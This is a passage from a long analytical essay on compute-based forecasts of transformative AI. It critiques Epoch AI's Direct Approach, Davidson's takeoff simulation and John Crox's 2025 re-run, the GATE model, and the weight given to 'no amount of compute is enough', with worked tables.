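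A judge who starts with even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 units of evidence. Human judges miss many of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the amount of text by a "slowdown" factor S:

tokens needed = S × 1.76 / (L − E).

DeepMind's model Chinchilla, trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, has an excess loss of about 0.24 under this law. An ideal judge would need seven tokens to identify it, and a human judge who is 50 times slower would need about 370.

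The excess loss shrinks slowly as compute grows. With DeepMind's values of α and β, and the best division of compute between parameters and data, it is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. Making a model convincing over ten times as much text therefore takes about 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute, as does satisfying a judge who is ten times quicker.

### The inputs and the resulting curve

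Epoch AI uses these distributions in its interactive model:

| Input | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text over which the model must be convincing | Lognormal, 80% between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens | Poll of Epoch AI staff |
| Human slowdown factor | Lognormal, median 53, 70% between about 10 and 290 | Poll of Epoch AI staff |
| α and β | Normal, means 0.34 and 0.28, standard deviation 0.05 each | DeepMind's scaling law |
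| A and B | Normal, standard deviation 25 each | DeepMind's scaling law |

Epoch AI bases the length of text on scientific papers because it thinks a system that could produce real scientific work would probably be transformative. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. The median length in the distribution is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers.

Putting the median length and slowdown into the formula gives about 10³⁵ FLOP. If we assume the scaling law is known exactly, as the original paper does, the two polled inputs give the bound a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. The middle 80% of the distribution then runs from 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

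In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, his introduction to the Direct Approach, Barnett criticised Cotra's distribution as relatively uninformative because it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yet the middle 90% of the distribution from his own inputs spans about 23 orders of magnitude. He conceded that the method involved a lot of guesswork and "massive uncertainty", and thought it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI.

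Epoch AI then adjusts this curve for the absence of TAI at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What a bound leaves open

Let U be the upper bound and R the compute actually required. If R is never greater than U, then for any amount of compute x,

P(R ≤ x) ≥ P(U ≤ x).

A 50% chance that the bound is below 10³⁵ FLOP means at least a 50% chance that 10³⁵ would be enough. This limits how pessimistic a forecaster can be, but the chance could still be 90% or close to 100%, because somebody might find a method that needs far less compute than imitating human text. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound and wanted the paper to make this more obvious.

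To turn the bound into a distribution for required compute, a forecaster has to decide how far below it the requirement lies. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to exceed a few orders of magnitude if developers keep using the same general kind of deep-learning model. It therefore takes each possible value of the bound and multiplies its distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A bound of 10³⁵ FLOP is ten orders of magnitude above 10²⁵, so the corresponding requirement is about 10³² FLOP.

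Under this rule, the gap grows with the bound, from about one order of magnitude at 10²⁸ FLOP to nearly six at 10⁴⁵, which is more than "a few". Uncertainty about the size of the gap should normally widen the distribution, but the rule narrows it, reducing a standard deviation of seven orders of magnitude to five.

An alternative is to subtract an uncertain gap from the upper bound. The table below compares Epoch AI's rule with subtracting a gap that averages three orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The comparison starts from a bell curve for the bound, centred on 10³⁵ FLOP with a standard deviation of seven orders of magnitude, and for simplicity rules out everything below 10²⁵ FLOP. The last row shows Barnett's personal distribution, treated the same way.

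| Distribution for required compute | 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | 10³⁵ FLOP is enough | 10⁴⁰ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound treated as the requirement | 17% | 46% | 74% |
| Epoch AI's 5/7 rule | 28% | 69% | 94% |
| Uncertain gap subtracted | 27% | 60% | 84% |
| Barnett's own estimate | 25% | 84% | Over 99% |

Allowing for the gap raises the probability for 10³⁰ FLOP by about ten percentage points, whichever rule the forecaster uses. The choice of rule matters more at the upper end, where Epoch AI's rule leaves 6% of the probability above 10⁴⁰ FLOP and subtracting the gap leaves 16%.

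### Whether the bound could be too low

All of this assumes that the upper bound holds. Barnett and Besiroglu call it soft, and several objections suggest that the true requirement could be higher.

One objection is that an ideal judge would notice any flaw in the text, but a human judge who is 50 times slower might miss flaws that matter. A higher slowdown factor therefore produces an earlier forecast but weakens the argument that a model is competent if its text is indistinguishable from a human's. Sempere also doubted that slowness is the right description of human error, because judges who knew their slowdown factor could correct for it and update faster. He thought they were more likely to misread some evidence, taking signs of a machine for signs of a human.

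Another objection is that DeepMind measured the scaling law on internet text, and scientific papers may follow a different one. Barnett accepted this in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* and suggested adding perhaps two orders of magnitude to correct for it. Even allowing for this, he thought that with 2022 algorithms, fewer than about 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough to imitate a human over more than the length of a typical paper.

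Readers raised further doubts in the discussion of *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, another posting of Barnett's introduction. One pointed out that the length of a result may be a poor measure of the reasoning behind it, since a very short equation describing nature can take a great deal of thought to find. Another argued that science requires observing the world, so a model might need a different kind of training data with its own scaling law. Barnett largely agreed. He said he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, and he called it a separate and questionable assumption that such models would soon transform the economy.

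### Barnett's own distribution

Barnett's personal distribution is centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Its middle 80% runs from about 10²⁸ to 10³⁶ FLOP.

He explained the figure after a commenter objected that the published curve's peak, near 10³⁵ FLOP, was too high. The commenter thought training by imitating humans was very inefficient and expected developers to switch to something better. GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly two orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, so a peak at 10³⁵ implied five more jumps of that size. The commenter thought a peak at about 10²⁹ FLOP, two jumps beyond GPT-4, was more reasonable.

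Barnett replied that the published curve described an upper bound, so his overall view was a few orders of magnitude lower. He also counted the jumps differently. He thought GPT-4 was about three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3 when better algorithms were included, which put 10³² FLOP only 2.3 jumps away. He gave 10²⁹ FLOP about a 15% chance of being enough, close to the 16% that his bell curve implies.

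The centre of his distribution matches the result of Epoch AI's 5/7 rule, but his distribution is narrower. That difference reflects his own judgement, because the polled inputs still give a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude after the rule is applied.

Barnett also defines the quantity differently from Cotra, whose figure is the smallest training run that would suffice for TAI. In a note to the *compute-based framework* essay, he defines it as the size of the largest training run in the year before TAI arrives, assuming nobody deliberately delays it. TAI arrives when, for example, world output rises 30% above its previous peak. If businesses take two years to adopt a sufficient model while developers keep building larger ones, his figure will be higher than hers.

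If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the largest training run of 2026 is equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. About 12% of Barnett's distribution lies below that level. If that much compute has not been enough, there is about a 9% chance that up to ten times as much would be. The log-uniform prior gives a similar probability after the same adjustment.

### How far the date moves

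Epoch AI combines the distribution with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when TAI will arrive. The version on its website gives a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Epoch AI presents this as an extrapolation of trends, not as its overall view. Barnett and Besiroglu, who invented the method, both expected later dates. Barnett's median in 2023 was 2045, after allowing for regulation and other delays. The description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast episode with Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, puts both guests' timelines at 2045 or later.

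A guide to the model, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, reports what happened when its writers changed the two polled inputs. They used a version with a median of 2033. The middle column below gives the effect on the median bound, calculated from the scaling law before the 5/7 rule:

| Change to the inputs | Rise in the median bound | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2033 |
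| Slowdown between 5 and 100, instead of 6.6 and 433 | 2.5 orders of magnitude | 2039 |
| Text ten times longer | 6.5 orders of magnitude | 2057 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 8 orders of magnitude | 2076 |

The slowdown ranges are 80% intervals. The delay for each extra order of magnitude increases down the table because Epoch AI assumes that spending and algorithmic progress eventually approach limits. Changes in the other direction have much less effect. Convergence Analysis could not get a median earlier than 2025 because the model already accounts for the absence of TAI.

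Narrowing the range of an input without moving its centre hardly changes the median date. One reader estimated a slowdown of between 25 and 75, based on how much coherent text ChatGPT could write. The middle of that range is close to Epoch AI's median of 53, so using it in an early version of the model moved the median date only from about 2041 to 2042.

The date also depends on inputs other than required compute. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* kept the compute distribution but replaced the estimates of spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' forecasts, and to 2065 with those of the superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The model's probability of TAI by 2070 was 65% with the experts' inputs and 53% with the superforecasters'. When asked directly, the experts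 had given a probability of 16% and the superforecasters 3.75%, so they evidently did not share the model's other assumptions.

### How much of the width is measured

The polled text length contributes a standard deviation of about 5.2 orders of magnitude to the bound, and the polled slowdown factor about 4.6. Epoch AI's ranges for the scaling-law parameters contribute about 4.1, nearly all of it from α and β. Since variances add, the polls account for roughly three quarters of the total variance and the scaling law for the rest.

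Even that quarter of the variance is probably too high, because Epoch AI draws the parameters independently, so many of its simulated laws would not fit the models that DeepMind trained. If A and B always changed with α and β to keep the law consistent with Chinchilla's loss, the scaling law would contribute only about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or 4% of the variance. Cotra's scaling-law constants have the same problem.

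The scaling law has a larger influence through its slope, which multiplies an error in either polled input by 6.5 on the logarithmic scale. Nobody has measured these inputs, although the scaling law itself has been measured fairly precisely. Two people who disagree by a factor of ten about how much text a model should have to write convincingly will disagree by more than six orders of magnitude about compute.

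The published law also did not fit DeepMind's data when Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in 2024. Convergence Analysis put Epoch's revised parameters into the original Python version of the model, which uses somewhat different assumptions from the interactive one. The median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The revised law is also steeper, so a tenfold change in text length or slowdown would alter the bound by about 5.6 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5.

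Researchers could measure the slowdown factor, unlike most of Cotra's inputs. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for deciding quickly and accurately whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing the volunteers' speed with an ideal judge's would give the factor. But even if the experiment determined it exactly, the standard deviation of the bound would fall only from about seven orders of magnitude to five, because the required length of text would still be a guess. To estimate that length, they suggest applying the method to games such as chess and Go, where researchers already know how much compute it took to reach human level.

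## Davidson's simulation of AI takeoff and its 2025 re-run

Most of the forecasts so far treat the growth of effective compute as continuing or slowing. But AI systems may speed up that growth once they can do part of the research, and nobody knows by how much. A simulation can include this effect. It can also randomly sample both the required compute and the inputs that determine growth, so that the spread of dates reflects uncertainty about all of them.

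Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, introduced The Uncertain Future, an interactive web application built on structured probabilistic models. They wanted forecasters to replace storytelling with probability distributions over many quantities at once, with room for extreme outcomes. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published two years after his report on priors, applies this approach to a simulated economy.

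### From one threshold to a curve

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and counts a task as automatable only if businesses could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

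Davidson's central estimate for full automation is a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He derives it from Cotra's distribution for transformative AI, which has a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP, by assuming that full automation takes ten times as much compute.

He then needs the compute requirement for 20% automation. He calls the distance between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap, and puts it at four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is weak and conflicting. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it five orders of magnitude. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. Extending this to a brain ten times larger gives 120 extra points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A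 model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude.

Horizon length could make the gap much wider. If training on data points of a few seconds is enough for 20% of tasks, but the rest need data points lasting months, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude. However, automating part of a job can be almost as hard as automating all of it, because the tasks depend on each other, and this would narrow the gap.

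The model fills in the rest of the curve with a fixed formula. A critic who examined the code found that the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation also determines the requirements below 20%. The middle column shows Davidson's best guess. The last column raises the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ FLOP and widens the gap to seven orders of magnitude, which keeps the requirement for 20% the same.

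| Share of tasks AI can perform | Gap of 4 orders of magnitude | Gap of 7 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| First tasks | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

Making the hardest tasks harder therefore makes the easiest ones easier. In the critic's test, this change meant AI could automate 6% of tasks about two and a half years earlier. The evidence about the gap doesn't support this effect.

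### How automation changes the timing

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and reads off from the curve what share of tasks AI can automate. Automation then raises economic output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which makes the next training run larger. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. It can rise further because many more AI systems can work on the automated tasks, but the tasks that people still do limit the gain. In a simplified version of the model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between

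1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³,

or between two and eight when x is one half.

Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential when it can automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending then rises quickly. The next table compares his best-guess dates with those from Cotra's method, which has no such feedback.

| Requirement for full automation | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
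|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

If the compute required is uncertain by six orders of magnitude, the forecast date varies by 19 years under Cotra's method but by only 12 in Davidson's model. (Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, which Davidson assumes needs a tenth as much compute as full automation.) The range is narrower in Davidson's model because partial automation speeds up research more when full automation is far away, especially since he pairs high compute requirements with wide gaps between partial and full automation. This result depends on partly capable systems actually speeding up research.

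The training requirement in Davidson's model also depends on how much computing power developers can use to run the trained system, since they can often improve its answers by letting it think for longer or make several attempts. Davidson calculates that by the time developers had enough computing power for a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP, they could run about ten trillion copies of the resulting system. They might instead train a system with 10³⁴ FLOP and use the spare computing power to make up for its weaknesses. He thinks this could lower the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude, and including it makes his best-guess date about five years earlier.

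### Drawing the inputs at random

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times. For each input, Davidson chose a best guess, a conservative value and an aggressive one. According to the notes in the Open Philanthropy edition of his report, half the draws come from a log-uniform distribution between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half from one between the best guess and the aggressive value. If the limits for the gap were one and eight orders of magnitude, for example, each order of magnitude below the best guess of four would get about 17% of the draws, and each one above it 12.5%. No draw falls outside the limits, so values that Davidson considered too extreme have zero probability in the simulation.

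Required compute is the one exception. The simulation draws it from Cotra's distribution, shifted up by one order of magnitude. Davidson also reduces from 10% to 4% the probability that the requirement exceeds the compute used by evolution.

He links some of the inputs so that they tend to move together:

- If spending grows quickly in one area of AI, it probably grows quickly in the others. This is the strongest of the main links.
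- A high training requirement tends to go with a wide gap, because expensive methods such as long-horizon training may be necessary only for the hardest tasks.
- A low training requirement tends to go with fast growth in investment, because spending starts from a lower base.

Davidson suspects that he made these correlations too strong, which would produce too many extreme results. The limits on each input make extreme results less common.

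Some combinations of required compute and gap size contradict what was already observable in 2023. If full automation needed 10³¹ FLOP and the gap were eight orders of magnitude, AI could have automated 20% of tasks with 10²³ FLOP, about the compute used to train AlphaStar. The simulation rejects any draw in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development (R&D). It then redraws every input except required compute, because Cotra had already adjusted that distribution for the failures up to 2020. The lack of automation in 2023 therefore lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude but leaves the distribution of required compute unchanged.

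### The spread of dates

Davidson also ran the simulation with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, for readers who found 10³⁶ too high. The table gives the year by which each percentage of simulations had reached AI that could automate all cognitive tasks.

| Share of simulations | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2028 |
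| 50% | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054 |

Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude makes the 20% date four years earlier, the median date ten years earlier, and the 80% date 26 years earlier. The first column's median of 2043 is ten years earlier than the median Davidson reports for Cotra's model.

The figures on the model's website vary slightly. Its *Monte Carlo analysis* page matches the first column and gives an 89% chance of full automation before 2100, but its *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045. A single run using the best guess for every input, including the allowance for longer thinking, reaches full automation in about 2040.

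### Which inputs matter most

To find out which inputs had the most influence, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. He ranked them by their effect on the length of the takeoff:

1. the training requirement for full automation
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the loss of efficiency when more researchers work at once
4. the progress in algorithms gained from additional research
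5. how much easier AI R&D is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the remaining human tasks hold back research
7. how far longer thinking can replace training compute.

Required compute is the most important of the model's many uncertain inputs. In his summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates about a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year if the median compute requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, and about a 40% chance if the median is 10³¹ FLOP.

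However, in this kind of test, an input that is uncertain by many orders of magnitude will usually rank above one with a narrow range, even if a small error in the second would change the result more. Changing one input at a time also misses effects that appear only when two change together. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the analysis as "superficial". And because Davidson ranked the inputs by their effect on the length of the takeoff, the list doesn't show which input most affects the date of full automation.

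### John Crox's re-run

In 2025, John Crox repeated the calculation with newer evidence. He started from the best-guess run and made two changes, first separately and then together.

Crox first changed the growth rates to match Epoch AI's estimates that the physical compute in training runs grows four- to fivefold each year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Davidson's model has no setting for algorithmic efficiency growth, so Crox set it indirectly. He kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research inputs yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and raised the growth of those inputs to a factor of 2.4 a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

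The second change lowered the estimate of required compute. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI R&D tasks, and he estimated their effective training compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. He then used Davidson's curve to calculate that full automation would need 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below the original figure.

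| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original growth | 2040 | 2032 |
| Growth based on Epoch AI's estimates | Late 2034 | Late 2028 |

Faster growth in compute alone saves about five years and the lower requirement alone saves eight. Together they save about 11 years instead of 13, because each order of magnitude takes less time to cross when compute grows quickly.

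Crox doubted that growth could continue at this pace, since training runs would soon need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He built three scenarios that combine different growth rates, automation levels and gaps. The central one reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035. His mean is 2030, close to the simple average of these dates. He worked out the scenarios in spreadsheets and added the effect of AI on research by hand, so 2030 is not the median of a new set of random simulations. Epoch AI's later test of AI systems on real work makes the aggressive date look very unlikely.

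### Assumed and observed growth

Crox compares growth of about 2.5 times a year in the original model with about 12 times in Epoch AI's data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on his work, gives 3.6 times for Cotra and Davidson and 10.7 times for the data. The physical growth in the first two rows is each assumed total divided by algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year.

| | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
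|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, according to Crox | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Assumed, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 0.56 |
| Observed, according to Crox | 4× | 3× | 12× | 1.08 |
| Observed, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× | 1.03 |

The two accounts agree about algorithms and differ only in their figures for physical compute. The difference is small for the observed rates, and for the assumed rates it probably depends on which years each account covers. In Davidson's simplified calculation without automation, effective compute first grows 5 times a year (0.7 orders of magnitude), then slows to 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude) when developers can no longer increase the share of the world's chips they use for training. The figure of 3.6 lies between these two rates, as an average over both periods would.

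This choice affects how wrong the original forecasts appear. Crossing the twelve orders of magnitude in Kokotajlo's thought experiment takes 30 years at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year and 22 years at 3.6 times, but 11 or 12 years at the two observed rates. Crox describes recent progress as about five times faster than the model assumed, which is the ratio of the annual growth factors, 12 and 2.5. The forecast date depends on the orders of magnitude gained per year, and by that measure progress was 2.7 times faster.

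Algorithms account for about three quarters of the underestimate according to the figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and about half according to Crox's. Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research" on them. She relied mainly on OpenAI's ImageNet result, but assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't directly improve their methods on a task that no system can yet do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that she should have assumed faster progress than on ImageNet, because ImageNet had become an easy problem and algorithms improve faster on hard ones. Davidson kept her cautious assumption, though he noted that a faster rate would make his dates two to five years earlier.

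Marius Hobbhahn complained in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. Davidson's simulation uses ranges, but this did little to prevent overconfidence. Crox's combined result of late 2028 falls in the earliest tenth of Davidson's distribution. The simulation randomly samples values around its best guesses, so if the best guess for growth is too low, most of the simulated dates will be too late.

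### What the 2.5% figure can show

The new growth rates come from measurements, although the rate for algorithms is still disputed. The requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP depends much more on judgement. Crox had some evidence of what AI could do, such as METR's tests, in which the best systems of late 2024 matched human researchers who had about four hours for an AI research task. But no test measures the share of all AI R&D that a system could automate, and Crox treats anything from 1% to 10% as reasonable.

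As a check, he considered what researchers would pay for AI tools. One per cent of the work of somebody earning $500,000 a year is worth about $400 a month, and he guesses that researchers would pay at least that much. This suggests that 1% is not too high, but it is little help in choosing between 2.5% and 5%.

To convert a percentage into a compute requirement, Crox also needs to know how much more compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate 1% of them. He uses Davidson's figure of six orders of magnitude, two to go from 1% to 20% and four to go from 20% to 100%. The next table shows the requirement under other assumptions, with the whole curve stretched or shrunk in proportion from a starting point of 10²⁷ FLOP.

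| Distance from 1% to 100% | Systems of 2024 automate 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 10³³ | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 10³⁵ | 10³⁴ | 10³³ |

Crox observes that his results are fairly robust to the percentage, and the table supports this. Raising the percentage from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, while the choice of distance changes it by about 3.

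His observation does show that something in Davidson's best guess was wrong. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of four, AI automates its first tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP. If systems trained with 10²⁷ FLOP already automate a noticeable share of research, the start of the curve has to move down by about three orders of magnitude, whatever the exact share. (Davidson does make research slightly easier to automate than other work, but this accounts for little of the difference.)

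Crox keeps the shape of the curve and lowers all of it, but the observation doesn't show that the top has to move. He could instead have kept the requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP and stretched the curve so that 1% and 100% were ten orders of magnitude apart. Early automation would then be easy, while the last tasks would remain very hard. Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% would be about 6.7 orders of magnitude, which is within the range Davidson considers plausible.

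A forecaster who is unsure about both the requirement for full automation and its distance from the requirement for 2.5% automation would normally change both estimates. Suppose the requirement starts at 10³⁶ FLOP with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, and the distance starts at 5.3 orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the two are independent, learning that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for 2.5% lowers the requirement to about 10³³ FLOP and raises the distance to six orders of magnitude. If they have a correlation of 0.5, which is one way to read Davidson's "medium" correlation, the distance stays at 5.3 and the requirement falls to 2 × 10³² FLOP, as in the re-run. Crox's single value is therefore a defensible centre for a new distribution. But even if the 10²⁷ FLOP figure were exactly right, the requirement for full automation would still have a standard deviation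 of more than two orders of magnitude, because the distance remains uncertain.

A smaller complication is that the website and Crox use the algorithms of 2022, whereas Davidson's report uses those of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, 2 × 10³² FLOP in 2022 terms would be about 2 × 10³³ in 2020 terms. The requirement would then have fallen by less than three orders of magnitude from a median of 10³⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms.

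### Epoch AI's GATE model

Davidson acknowledges making "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes before and after people recognise AI's potential. Epoch AI tried to improve on this in *GATE* (2025), an economic model that determines investment within the simulation and includes the costs of expanding quickly. *GATE* still treats compute and algorithms as the inputs to AI development, which it connects to models of automation and economic growth. Its results therefore depend, as Davidson's do, on assumptions about how compute turns into automation. Users can change the parameters on a website and see the effect on the economy.

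Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours reviewing the paper. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that it showed better than earlier models how automation earns money that developers can invest in more chip factories. But he found it unclear how the model treated the questions he considered most important, such as how returns to algorithmic research fall as algorithms approach their limits. As far as he could tell, its assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people.

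He also tried the website. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely, and he couldn't tell which parameters caused the difference. He suspected that he disagreed with the model's structure in ways that he couldn't correct by changing the settings.

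## The probability that no amount of compute is enough

Davidson's takeoff simulation leaves a 4% probability that the requirement exceeds the compute used by evolution. Cotra's mixture leaves 10% for requirements above all six of her hypotheses. These figures allow for the possibility that training runs keep growing and never produce TAI. People who expect that outcome may have any of three claims in mind:

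| Claim | Required compute | What could still bring TAI |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement lies above the modelled range | Finite but enormous | Better algorithms, cheaper hardware |
| Current methods fail at any scale | Infinite | A new method |
| Nobody will ever afford a sufficient run | Possibly within the range | Cheaper hardware, larger budgets, better algorithms |

Every improvement in algorithms makes a requirement of 10⁴⁵ FLOP easier to reach, but if current methods fail at any scale, making them a thousand times more efficient doesn't help, and the date depends on when somebody invents a different method. The third claim is that the compute would cost too much. At Epoch AI's 2023 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a run of 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is within Cotra's range, would cost about two billion times the world's yearly output.

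Paul Christiano's figures for Cotra's model show how much the third claim contributes. Even after computers become about ten million times cheaper, the model puts the probability of TAI by 2100 at only 78%. Of the remaining 22 percentage points, 10 are for requirements above the range covered by the six hypotheses, and 12 are for requirements within that range that would still be too expensive for anyone to meet this century.

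### Cotra's 10%

Cotra thinks a 25% probability that the compute requirement exceeds all her hypotheses would also be defensible, but she doesn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more. Her estimates could be too low if developers need a model many orders of magnitude larger than the brain, or far more data than she assumes. The training procedure might also be fundamentally limited. It improves a network in small steps, so it could get stuck at a mediocre network that no small step improves, even if a much better one exists. She assumes that TAI will not arrive this century in either case, so her dates don't depend on which explanation is true.

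She gives three reasons for keeping the figure low. One is that machine learning has already matched some animal abilities with far less compute than evolution used. Training AlphaStar took less compute than one second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with nerve cells, which were probably like tiny jellyfish, but it can play a complex strategy game. However, this comparison includes only abilities that researchers have managed to reproduce, and they may do much worse on the ones they haven't.

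She also expects engineers to waste less computation than natural selection did.

Cotra's remaining reason is the size of the evolution figure. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on much more data than existing trends suggest it would need. Most experts have never considered such a run, so Cotra thinks even those who are very pessimistic about machine learning could accept that it would work. This is a good argument against being confident that it would fail, but nobody has direct evidence that it would succeed, which makes it hard to choose between 10% and 25%.

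The choice matters mainly for later dates. The next table uses the same bell curves for the six hypotheses as before and keeps their relative weights:

| Probability of "none of the six" | Probability that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 10% | 18% | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP |
| 25% | 15% | 6 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| 50% | 10% | None |

Raising the probability that no amount of compute is enough from 10% to 25% delays the median date by about four years at the pace in Cotra's report, and at 50% the forecast has no median date.

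Cotra assumes that TAI would not arrive this century if none of her six hypotheses is correct, an assumption she calls "somewhat conservative". She lets better algorithms reduce the compute requirement under the six hypotheses, but not in this case. Eighty years of research could still reduce a very large requirement or replace the methods of 2020.

### Davidson's weight on impossibility

In his report on priors, Davidson considers a stronger claim, that AGI is impossible by any method. Unless they include a probability that this is true, his priors all imply that AGI will arrive eventually if research and compute keep growing. He gives impossibility an initial weight of 10% in his central and high estimates and 20% in his low one. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, but his definition also requires AGI to cost no more than a human worker, so the weight could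 cover the possibility that human-level AI will always cost more.

This weight rises with every year that passes without AGI. Suppose impossibility starts at 20% and the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/100. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 years without success is 99/(99 + 64), or 61%. If it is impossible, the chance is 100%. By 2020 the weight on impossibility is therefore

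0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) = 29%.

The forecast for 2036 falls from 8.9% to 71% of that, or 6.3%. Davidson repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities:

| First-trial probability | Probability by 2020 that AGI is impossible, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036, allowing for impossibility | AGI by 2036, ignoring impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
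| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

In the last three rows, the forecast probability of AGI falls as the first-trial probability rises. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in its first year would see 64 years of failure as strong evidence that it is impossible. Davidson finds this change of mind implausibly large and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. He says that allowing for impossibility lowers the forecast by at most about five percentage points. That holds for the first-trial probabilities he considers reasonable, but the last row of his table shows a fall of 12 points.

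### How failure raises the probability of "never"

The same calculation works for compute. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to "never" and spreads the other 90% evenly over the 18 orders of magnitude from 10²³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so that each gets 5%. After k orders of magnitude have failed, 100 − 5k percentage points remain, and the probability of "never" is

10 / (100 − 5k).

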